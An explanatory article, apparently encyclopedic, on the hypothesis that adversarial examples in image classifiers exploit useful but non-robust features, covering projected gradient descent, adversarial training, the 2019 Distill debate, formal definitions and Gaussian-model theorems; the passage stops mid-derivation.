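# Adversarial examples as non-robust but predictive features

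## What the hypothesis claims

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it while a human still sees the original class. The best-studied cases are images. A neural network may correctly label a photograph as a dog, then as a cat after someone shifts the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues described the phenomenon in 2013 and 2014, and researchers have disagreed about its cause since. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these small changes succeed because they alter patterns that do predict the correct class, but that people do not use and mostly cannot see.

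### Images, budgets and the standard attack

Most experiments on the hypothesis use two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds small colour pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, ship, dog and frog. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Ilyas and colleagues merged 203 of those classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They avoided the full collection because training a model to resist attacks on all of ImageNet was difficult and took a great deal of computation. The nine classes are uneven in size, with 118 of the original classes in "dog" and only three in "frog".

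The limit on how far an attacker may change an image is the perturbation budget, written ε. To apply a budget, researchers need a way to measure the size of a change δ, which is itself a list of 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 picture. Two measures, or norms, are common. The L∞ norm is the largest single entry in the list. With an L∞ budget of 8/255, no colour value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, though every value may move that far at once. The L2 norm is the overall size of the change:

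$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

Ilyas and colleagues used L2 budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. A budget of 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image changes each pixel value by about 0.009, a little more than two brightness steps. An attacker could instead change a few pixels much more. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used an L2 budget of 2.5 on CIFAR-10, five times as large, so his success rates cannot be compared directly with theirs.

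A budget only crudely approximates which images look alike to people. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wanted the set of permitted changes to capture this similarity. They used the L∞ limit but called for better notions of similarity. A slight rotation of a photograph, for instance, leaves its class obvious but can change thousands of pixel values by more than any of these budgets allows.

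Finding an adversarial example within the budget is an optimisation problem. A network with weights θ has a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of image x. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Both use the gradient of the loss. The attacker's gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change as each colour value in the image increased. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.

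Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack in this literature, uses many small moves:

1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move a small step of size α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the total change now exceeds the budget, project the image back to the nearest point within it.
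5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

For an L∞ budget the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where S is the set of permitted changes and Π is the projection. Nakkiran's L∞ attack took ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A colour value that the gradient pushes upwards every time reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there. The remaining steps still matter, because the gradient shifts as the image changes and some values turn round. For L2 budgets, researchers scale the whole gradient to a fixed length in place of taking signs. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, say "cat", lowers the loss for "cat" where the basic attack raises the loss for "dog". This targeted version is the one that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their relabelled training sets.

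To test how well PGD finds the worst permitted change, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that such attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss. A model's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on its true resistance, and a stronger attack could lower that limit.

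### Training with and without an adversary

Standard training fits a model to the training images as they are. It looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst the budget permits:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

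The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of training images, the researcher runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues ran seven PGD steps per image, each of size ε/5, so every weight update took several times as much computation as in standard training.

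Two measurements describe the result. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them within a stated budget. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, both ways on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 ε = 0.5 |
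|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The standard model classifies 19 in 20 ordinary pictures correctly but none of the pictures attacked at the larger budget. Adversarial training recovers most of that loss but lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 4.4 points.

The drop in accuracy on ordinary images may mean that adversarial training forces the model to stop using something helpful. If the training only repaired defects, one might expect accuracy on these images to improve, or at least not fall. But the drop could have other causes. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unmodified images, so a network of a given size might lose accuracy simply because it has a harder function to fit. Experiments on the patterns themselves are needed to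 decide between these explanations.

### Bugs or features

Before 2019, researchers had attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks over short distances, to overfitting on limited training data, and to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where any boundary between classes can lie close to a large share of the points. Ilyas and colleagues objected that much of this work treated adversarial examples as aberrations, and so treated robustness as a goal engineers could pursue separately from accuracy.

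The authors' own account starts from the fact that standard training optimises only for accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal in the data that improves its predictions. People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but training does not favour an ear over a faint pixel pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. The authors call such a pattern a non-robust feature if it predicts the label on natural images but a change within the budget can erase or reverse the connection. Features that stay predictive under every permitted change are robust. The formal definitions express both ideas in terms of correlations. The hypothesis is that image datasets contain many useful non-robust features, that standard models rely on them, and that attacks work by altering them.

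Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) later replied to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, where they contrasted the hypothesis with its main rival by describing two possible worlds.

In World 1, adversarial examples come from bugs, meaning that a trained model is sensitive to directions in the input that correspond to no predictive pattern in the data. Suppose a classifier adds up a score that is positive for "cat" and negative for "dog", and training has left it with a very large weight on some quantity f(x) that is unrelated to whether a natural image shows a cat or a dog. If f(x) stays near zero on ordinary photographs, the large weight barely affects test accuracy. An attacker can then push f(x) slightly above zero to get "cat" or slightly below to get "dog", which exploits a flaw in this one model and adds no information about either animal.

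The hypothesis claims that adversarial examples exploit features that help predict the correct label but that people don't use. Suppose photographs of cats tend to carry a faint, fine-grained texture that photographs of dogs lack. People can't see the texture, but a model that uses it will classify new, unmodified photographs more accurately than one that doesn't. If an attacker adds the texture to a picture of a dog, the model will classify it as a cat. That answer fits the training data, in which the texture does go with cats. It counts as an error only because people judge the picture by the animal's shape.

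If perturbations towards "cat" contain a real feature of cats, a second model trained on them should learn something about real cats, whereas it should learn nothing about them if the perturbations only exploit flaws in the first model. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by relabelling perturbed images with the attacker's target class and training new models on them. The new models had good accuracy on ordinary test images, which the researchers took as evidence that the perturbations contain real features. They also used this idea to explain why an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. Two models trained on similar data will probably learn similar features, so altering one of those features misleads both.

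Engstrom and colleagues remark that World 1 would be good news, because robustness might then follow from building better, bug-free models, for example by reducing overfitting. In World 2, a more accurate model may be just as vulnerable, because its accuracy comes partly from the faint texture. Making it robust requires adversarial training or some other restriction that stops it from using patterns that do predict the label, which means giving up any accuracy those patterns provide. Ilyas and colleagues also conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". The line between robust and non-robust features depends on which changes people regard as small, and neither the data nor the training objective contains that information.

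### What the authors do not claim

The paper's title denies that adversarial examples are bugs, and its abstract attributes them directly to non-robust features. Many readers took this to mean that every adversarial example is a feature. Engstrom and colleagues rejected that reading. They noted that earlier papers had proved that overfitting and high dimension can produce adversarial examples, and they accepted Nakkiran's demonstration that adversarial examples that are not features can be constructed for real image classifiers. Nakkiran described one world where adversarial examples are bugs and another where they are features, and wrote that the two are compatible "and in fact, we are in both". A footnote in the August 2019 revision allows for other causes and cites his work.

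Engstrom and colleagues also do not claim that the dataset alone makes models vulnerable. A dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a given model never learns, and they allow that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause vulnerability. But they hold that the training method is not solely responsible either. By altering only the training images, they obtained partly robust models from standard training, with the same kind of network and the same optimiser that normally produce vulnerable ones.

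With these concessions, the hypothesis is only that useful non-robust features exist, that standard models use them, and that standard attacks alter them. This is easier to defend than the paper's title, and it still supports the main practical conclusion, since a model with every bug removed would remain open to attack through its features. But it leaves open how much of a network's vulnerability comes from features. Removing bugs would get engineers most of the way to a robust model if that share is small, but would achieve very little if features account for nearly all of the vulnerability. Much of the later dispute is about how large the share is in real networks.

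*Distill*, an online machine learning journal, published six invited comments with the original authors' replies on 6 August 2019. Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer wrote one together, Gabriel Goh wrote two, and Reiichiro Nakano, Preetum Nakkiran and Eric Wallace wrote one each. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Goh and Nakkiran both began as sceptics, wrote their own versions of the relabelling experiment and reproduced the effect. None of the commentators reported a failed replication. The basic observations were therefore well supported within three months of the original paper, but the argument over what they mean continues. *Distill*'s contributors argued over leakage, distillation and bugs, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, superposition,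 in which a network represents more features than it has neurons to represent them separately.

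## Defining useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for the simplest classification problem, with two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and note that the framework extends easily to more classes. Inputs x and their labels come from a distribution D, which one can picture as all the photographs of cats and dogs that a model might meet. A feature is any function f from inputs to real numbers. It could be the brightness of one pixel, a score for how furry the animal looks, or the output of a unit deep inside a network. The authors shift and scale every feature so that over D it has mean zero and variance one:

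$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1$$

Otherwise anyone could double a feature's score in the definitions below by doubling its values.

### The three definitions

A feature is ρ-useful, for a number ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over inputs and labels from D. The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature and the label have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. A feature's usefulness is the largest ρ for which the inequality holds. It is at most 1, and only a feature identical to the label reaches 1. A feature unrelated to the label has usefulness 0. If f reliably has the wrong sign, then −f is useful.

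A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for γ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Δ(x) is the set of changes that the attacker may make to x, for example every δ with an L2 norm of at most 0.5. The infimum (inf) is the lowest value that y·f(x+δ) can reach or approach over that set. The definition takes the infimum for each input before averaging, which corresponds to an attacker who knows the label and picks the worst change for each input.

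The infimum uses the original input's label, so the formula assumes that no permitted perturbation changes the true class. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls perturbations that preserve the true class "irrelevant" and those that change it "relevant". If the budget were large enough to turn a cat into a dog, a feature that correctly followed the change would count as non-robust.

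A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. This means the attack must push the feature's average correlation with the label below zero. A feature whose usefulness falls from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack therefore still counts as robust. Ilyas and colleagues set no minimum for ρ, so how useful a feature must be is a matter of judgement.

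A classifier in this framework adds up features with weights and takes the sign of the total, C(x) = sgn(b + Σ w_f f(x)), where b is a constant. The simplest training loss is the negative average of y times that total. Multiplied out, it becomes

$$-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] \;-\; \sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]$$

so each feature affects the loss only through its weight and its usefulness. Robustness appears nowhere in the expression.

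### Two coordinates with equal usefulness

Suppose each input consists of two numbers and the two classes are equally common. Coordinate 1 averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with variance 1 within each class. Coordinate 2 averages +0.1 and −0.1 in the same classes, with variance 0.01, so it has the same distribution as coordinate 1 at a tenth of the scale. The noise in the two coordinates is independent.

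Both coordinates have mean zero over the two classes combined, so they only need scaling to unit variance. The mean of x₁² is 1² + 1 = 2, so the feature is x₁/√2 and its usefulness is 1/√2, or 0.71. The mean of x₂² is 0.1² + 0.01 = 0.02, so the feature is x₂/0.141 and its usefulness is 0.1/0.141, also 0.71. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of either coordinate gives the right class 84% of the time.

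To see what an attack does to each, it helps to have a formula for linear features, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived in his comment for *Distill*. A linear feature is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, scaled to variance one:

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

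The vector a holds the weights. The data norm ‖a‖_Σ is the typical size of the weighted sum on natural inputs, because aᵀΣa equals the average of (aᵀx)². Since f is linear, f(x+δ) = f(x) + f(δ), and so

$$y\cdot f(x+\delta) = y\cdot f(x) + \frac{y\; a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The attacker controls only the last term. If a budget allows δ it also allows −δ, so the sign of y makes no difference, and the attacker simply makes aᵀδ as negative as possible. Its lowest value within the budget is −ε‖a‖_*, where the dual norm ‖a‖_* is by definition the largest value of aᵀδ over changes of size 1. Averaging over D gives Goh's formula:

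$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

For an L2 budget, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of a. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, since the attacker can move every coordinate by the full ε at once. A feature equal to a single coordinate has one weight of 1, so its dual norm is 1 under both budgets.

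| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Class means | ±1 | ±0.1 |
| Variance within a class | 1 | 0.01 |
| Data norm | 1.41 | 0.141 |
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Loss to an attack with ε = 0.5 | 0.35 | 3.54 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.35 | −2.83 |

At this budget, coordinate 1 is robust and coordinate 2 is useful but non-robust. With Gaussian noise, the attack lowers the accuracy of coordinate 1's sign from 84% to 69% and makes coordinate 2's sign wrong almost every time. Robustness depends on the budget, since both coordinates are robust at ε = 0.05 and neither is at any ε above 1.

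With a weight of 1 on each scaled feature, the standard loss is −1.41 for both coordinates together and −0.71 for coordinate 1 alone, so standard training does better with both. Under an L2 attack with ε = 0.5, the loss is +2.14 for both and −0.35 for coordinate 1 alone. Adversarial training therefore does better without coordinate 2, even though the two coordinates carry the same amount of information about the class.

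### Goh's two constructions

Goh looked for useful but non-robust features in the truck and frog images of CIFAR-10. He tested the singular vectors of the data, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along each. Images vary little along the directions that capture fine, high-frequency detail, so a small perturbation is large by comparison. These directions were less robust but also less useful. Directions that were both useful and non-robust were "conspicuously absent", so Goh built them by combining singular vectors.

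Goh built one kind of useful, non-robust feature by adding up many weak, non-robust features, each with the sign that matches its slight correlation with the label. The idea comes from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), whose setting also inspired the definitions of robust and non-robust features. For example, if 100 independent coordinates each have class means of ±0.1 and variance 1, a single coordinate has a usefulness of only 0.10. Their average has the same class means but a variance of 0.01, which raises its usefulness to 0.71. An L∞ attack with ε = 0.5 lowers that to −2.83. An L2 attack with the same ε lowers it only to 0.35, because the attacker must divide the change among all 100 coordinates. The same feature can thus be robust or non-robust depending on the norm. Goh regards this construction as the closest in spirit to what Ilyas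 and colleagues had in mind.

Goh's other construction is an objection to the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, because a mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one also meets it. For example, we can add three times a coordinate of pure noise, with mean zero and variance 0.01 in both classes, to coordinate 1. The noise makes up only about 4% of the mixture's variance, so the usefulness hardly drops, from 0.71 to 0.69. But the weight vector (1, 3) has length 3.16, and Goh's formula gives a usefulness under attack of −0.40 at an L2 budget of 0.5. Most of this fragility comes from the noise, even though all of the mixture's predictive power comes from coordinate 1, which is robust.

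This matters because a mixture is much closer to a bug than to a feature. A network that computed the mixture would be vulnerable to attack only because it put weight on noise. Removing that weight would make the network more robust without reducing its accuracy, whereas removing the average of the 100 weak coordinates would discard information about the class.

### Nakkiran's objection

Nakkiran argues that the definition of non-robust features is vacuous because every distribution has features that satisfy it, so finding them in CIFAR-10 reveals nothing about that dataset's structure. He adds that every robust feature f has a non-robust counterpart f′ that agrees with it on the data distribution, so the definition depends heavily on which family of classifiers one considers.

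He states this without a construction, but a simple one exists. Let N be a set of inputs so sparse that natural data never land on it, yet with members arbitrarily close to every possible input, as the fractions are among the real numbers. Let f′ equal −f on N and f everywhere else. On natural data f′ and f are the same, so they have the same mean, variance and usefulness. But an attacker can always reach a point of N with a minute change, and there the feature has the wrong sign. If f is coordinate 1, f′ has a usefulness of 0.71 on natural data and at most −0.71 under attack, however small the attack budget.

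Ordinary networks compute continuous functions, so they can't compute such a function exactly, but they can come close. Nakkiran trained a network to separate nearly all-black from nearly all-white images, with 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier for this problem withstands L∞ changes of up to 0.9. His network, trained until it had also fitted the wrong labels, changed its answer on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. If the network's output still tracks the label on unmodified images, that output counts as a useful, non-robust feature, even though Nakkiran thinks the dataset has no fragile direction. He wants a definition that refers only to the geometry of the data, but knows of no satisfactory one.

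### The reply from the experiments

Ilyas and colleagues concede Goh's point in a remark added to their paper, but answer that their experiments establish something stronger than their definitions can express. Engstrom and colleagues explain the argument for the dataset in which each image is perturbed towards the next class in a fixed order and given that class's label. If the non-robust features were all mixtures, the perturbation would reverse only the useless part of each.

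The mixture above shows why a new model would then fail. An L2 attack with ε = 0.5 moves coordinate 1 by only 0.16 and the noise coordinate by 0.47. After the attack, an input from class +1, now relabelled −1, averages 0.84 in coordinate 1 and −0.47 in the noise coordinate. A model trained on these inputs wrongly learns that a positive coordinate 1 means class −1 and that the noise coordinate matters. On unmodified inputs it does no better than chance, and probably worse. By contrast, Ilyas and colleagues got 43.7% accuracy on the unmodified CIFAR-10 test set, where chance is 10%.

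That answers Goh on whether such features exist, since some of what the attack changed must have been predictive in its own right. It leaves open how many of a network's fragile features are mixtures, because an attack can alter both kinds at once. It also doesn't fix the definition. Goh was surprised that the fixed-order experiment separates the two kinds when the definition cannot. He called finding a definition that does so an open problem, and the authors agreed.

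The reply by Engstrom and colleagues to Nakkiran addresses the bugs he constructs but not his charge of vacuity. The same argument answers part of that charge. If an attack merely nudged images onto the points where a counterpart f′ misbehaves, the robust feature f would still indicate the original class, and a model trained on the new labels would again learn the association backwards. Counterparts of this kind therefore cannot produce the 43.7% accuracy. But this argument defends a different claim. Any dataset whose inputs predict their labels has useful, non-robust features in the formal sense, so showing this needs no experiment. The experiments support the more substantial claim that networks trained in the usual way rely on fragile patterns from which other networks can learn to classify natural images. This claim concerns both data and networks, which brings it close to Nakkiran's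 complaint about classifier families. Engstrom and colleagues come closest to accepting that complaint when they concede that architecture may matter.

### Later definitions

Most later authors have dropped the idea that any function can be a feature. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) count only the units in a network's representation layer, whose outputs feed the final linear classifier, and write that "a feature is a property of a classifier". This definition excludes artificial counterparts, since a network has a fixed list of units. A single unit can still combine a robust signal with fragile noise.

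Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derive features from an idealised network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitesimal steps. Such a network behaves like a kernel machine, a simpler model that compares each new input with the training inputs through a fixed similarity function, which here depends only on the architecture. Tsilivis and Kempe split the resulting predictor into component functions and rate each for usefulness and robustness. The first few components tend to be robust. The features therefore depend on the architecture rather than on chance variation between training runs, though real networks only approximate the idealisation.

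Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, try to separate robust from non-robust features inside a network. They start from an adversarially trained network and add random noise to each channel (output map) of its last convolutional layer. For each image, they fit the amount of noise per channel to balance two aims: the network should still predict the correct label, and the noisy channels should keep little information about the image beyond what that prediction needs. They call a channel robust if its fitted noise variance exceeds the largest natural variance of any channel, and non-robust otherwise.

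On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, the robust channels alone classified 99.87% of unmodified images correctly and 99.38% after a PGD attack, compared with 79.73% and 44.71% for the whole network. This gap is suspicious because the fit uses each image's true label, so the choice of channels itself carries information about the label. The high scores may reflect that information more than any robustness in the channels. The criterion also measures tolerance to random noise, which is easier to withstand than a worst-case change, and a channel can count as "non-robust" without being useful.

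Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, still judge features by their correlation with the label but change the perturbation. The original definition uses the worst perturbation for each feature, whereas theirs uses the single perturbation that most increases the whole network's loss. A feature is robust if it stays correlated with its class after that perturbation, and non-robust if it becomes correlated with another class. This definition matches what PGD does in practice, but it also counts a fragile pattern as robust if the attack on the network does not alter it.

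Two other works define robustness without reference to prediction. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) studies fog, blur and similar damage to images, and treats robustness as a property of a feature regardless of its effect on the network's predictions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls a feature non-robust if an attack moves its value far from the original. These definitions are easier to apply, but they cannot distinguish a bug from a feature, because both are sensitive to attack.

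In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) keep the 2019 definitions and add a test for whether a given perturbation alters what they call data features. For each model under attack, they train four more with the same architecture and procedure but different random starting weights. They measure how far the perturbation shifts the four models' average prediction, and divide by the typical difference in that prediction between unmodified images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the perturbation shifts the independent models' predictions about as much as a change of class would. A score near 0 means that it exploits a quirk of the attacked model, which they call an adversarial bug.

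For a standard ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks at an L∞ budget of 3/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 0.2% at 8/255. By this measure, bugs account for many of the weakest attacks and almost none of the stronger ones. Repeating the fixed-order experiment with perturbations built to have no effect on the other models lowered accuracy on unmodified images from 33.4% to 7.8%, which suggests that the score does pick out something predictive.

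The score works well for Nakkiran's counterparts, since independently trained models are unlikely to share the same artificial flaw. It is less reliable for Goh's mixtures, because if all five models put weight on the same useless direction, perhaps because their architecture biases them toward it, the perturbation would score as a change to a data feature. And because the score measures whether a perturbation affects other models, it cannot be independent evidence that adversarial examples transfer because of shared features. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuous spectrum, and they warn that the score may fail where training runs differ widely. They also hold that features depend on how a model processes the input and that the dataset does not uniquely determine them.

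## Mathematical models in which non-robust features arise

Besides their experiments, Ilyas and colleagues analyse a problem so simple that the data alone determine which features a classifier learns. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean yμ and covariance Σ, so the two classes have opposite means and the same spread. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It then assigns a new input to the class under which that input is more probable. This rule is linear:

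$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\big(x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu\big)$$

When the coordinates vary independently, multiplying the mean vector by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate's mean by its variance. In the two-coordinate example, the means are 1 and 0.1 and the variances are 1 and 0.01, so the weights are 1 and 10. The classifier with these weights is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for either coordinate alone, and no other classifier does better on this data.

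### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

The covariance also defines a way of measuring distance. The Mahalanobis distance from x to a class mean is

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

which measures how far x lies from the mean in units of the data's own spread. A move of 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along coordinate 1 and a full standard deviation along coordinate 2. An attacker with an L2 budget pays the same price for both.

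The authors' first theorem attributes vulnerability to this mismatch. They consider an attacker who raises the loss but pays a penalty for the size of the change, with C setting the price. (The printed theorem penalises the size itself, while the proof uses its square.) For independent coordinates with variances σᵢ², the attack increases the average squared Mahalanobis distance by

$$\sum_i \left[\Big(1 + \frac{1}{C\sigma_i^2 - 1}\Big)^2 - 1\right]$$

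For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, which is when the data's distance and the attacker's distance agree up to a scale factor. With C = 200, coordinate 1 contributes 0.01 and coordinate 2 contributes 3. If both coordinates had a variance of 0.505, which gives the same total variance, they would together contribute 0.04.

The class means do not appear in this formula. If the two classes had the same mean in coordinate 2, that coordinate would carry no information and the classifier would give it zero weight, yet the formula would still give 3.01. This happens because the loss measures how well a Gaussian fits each class, so an attacker can raise it by pushing an input further from its own class mean in any direction, including away from the other class. The theorem therefore connects vulnerability to the geometry of the data, but it does not separate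 fragile directions that predict the class from those that don't, and the hypothesis depends on that distinction.

### What robust training does to the weights

The second theorem describes what the learner estimates when an attacker perturbs every training input. The estimated mean stays the same, but the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

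where I is the identity matrix, which corresponds to ordinary L2 distance, and 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. With no attacker, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ. With a large budget, the identity term dominates and the classifier approaches one that picks the class whose mean is nearer in L2 distance. In between, the learner uses a blend of the two distances.

In the example, setting 1/λ = 0.1 raises the variance of coordinate 1 from 1 to 1.19 and that of coordinate 2 from 0.01 to 0.137. Dividing the means by these variances gives weights of 0.84 and 0.73 instead of 1 and 10. The corresponding budget is ε ≈ 0.285. This figure is approximate for two coordinates because Ilyas and colleagues limit the average squared size of the changes, which matches a limit on each change only when there are many dimensions.

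To find accuracy under attack, suppose the attacker moves every input by 0.285 in the direction that hurts the classifier most. This lowers the classifier's average score for the right class by 0.285 times the length of its weight vector.

| Classifier | Weights | Accuracy, unmodified | Accuracy, L2 attack of 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1, 10 | 92% | 27% |
| Robust, trained at ε ≈ 0.063 | 0.98, 3.82 | 90% | 59% |
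| Robust, trained at ε ≈ 0.285 | 0.84, 0.73 | 86% | 76% |
| Coordinate 1 only | 1, 0 | 84% | 76% |

Robust training at the full budget lowers accuracy on unmodified inputs by six points and raises accuracy under attack by 49 points. It does this by giving up most of the predictive information in coordinate 2. A classifier that ignored coordinate 2 would be equally accurate under this attack.

Ilyas and colleagues also describe a similar distribution without this trade-off, where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still finds a non-robust classifier because it uses a second coordinate that predicts the label but that an attacker can easily change. Adversarial training finds the robust one.

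### Gradients that point from one class to the other

Tsipras and colleagues had noticed that the input gradients of robust image models look more meaningful to people than those of standard models. The third theorem offers an explanation. In a linear classifier, the gradient with respect to the input points along the weight vector. Let κ be the largest variance divided by the smallest. Over all possible class means, the smallest cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the line joining the means is

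$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa}$$

Robust training lowers κ from 100 to 8.7 in the example, which reduces the worst possible angle from 79° to 53°. The example's means are the worst case for the standard classifier, and with these means the angle falls from 79° to 35°. An attack on the robust classifier therefore moves an input roughly in the direction from a typical member of one class to a typical member of the other, whereas an attack on the standard classifier moves it mostly along coordinate 2, where the classes barely differ in absolute terms.

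### What the Gaussian model assumes

In this model, maximum likelihood recovers the true μ and Σ, so the standard classifier is the best one possible and has no bugs. The model shows that features can cause vulnerability on their own, but it can't be used to estimate how much of a real network's vulnerability they cause, because it rules out bugs from the start. It also assumes that the learner knows the whole distribution.

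Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, drop the assumption of unlimited data. They argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust at recognising images, because people usually are. They then construct a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning the robust one takes an exponential amount of data. On datasets such as CIFAR-10, they found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance. They also found low-magnitude directions in the data that, like coordinate 2, help a standard classifier generalise but can't be used by a robust one. On this account, robust models do badly partly because they have to learn from the remaining directions, which takes far more examples.

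Two works from 2026 apply the Gaussian approach to other questions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* concerns inputs with two attributes and a correlation in the training data that disappears at test time. It gives a formula for the linear classifier that results from training on perturbed inputs, and compares its accuracy on each subgroup with that of a classifier trained on clean inputs. The worked case gives every direction the same variance, so the mismatch in the first theorem of Ilyas and colleagues does not arise. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* analyzes simplified transformers, which infer a classification rule from examples in their input. The analysis still uses Gaussian data, but the paper also includes experiments on real benchmark datasets.

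### Why a network can learn from perturbations with wrong labels

The main experimental evidence for the hypothesis is that networks trained on perturbed and relabelled images go on to classify ordinary images correctly. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave what they describe as the first theoretical justification of this result. They study a network with one hidden layer, two classes and training inputs that are nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem by Spencer Frei and colleagues implies that such a network, after training for long enough, classifies an input z by the sign of

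$$F(z) = \sum_n \lambda_n\, y_n\, \langle x_n, z\rangle$$

where xₙ and yₙ are the training inputs and labels, the angle brackets denote the inner product, and the λₙ are positive numbers within a known range. In other words, the network compares z with every training input and lets each one vote for its own class.

The most effective L2 perturbation towards a new label y′ₙ is then

$$\eta_n = \epsilon\, y'_n\, u, \qquad u = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k \lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}$$

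For cats and dogs, the perturbation towards "cat" is a faint blend of all the cat training images minus a blend of all the dog images, though it may look like noise.

Now train a new network on the perturbed inputs with their new labels. Its decision for an input z is the sign of

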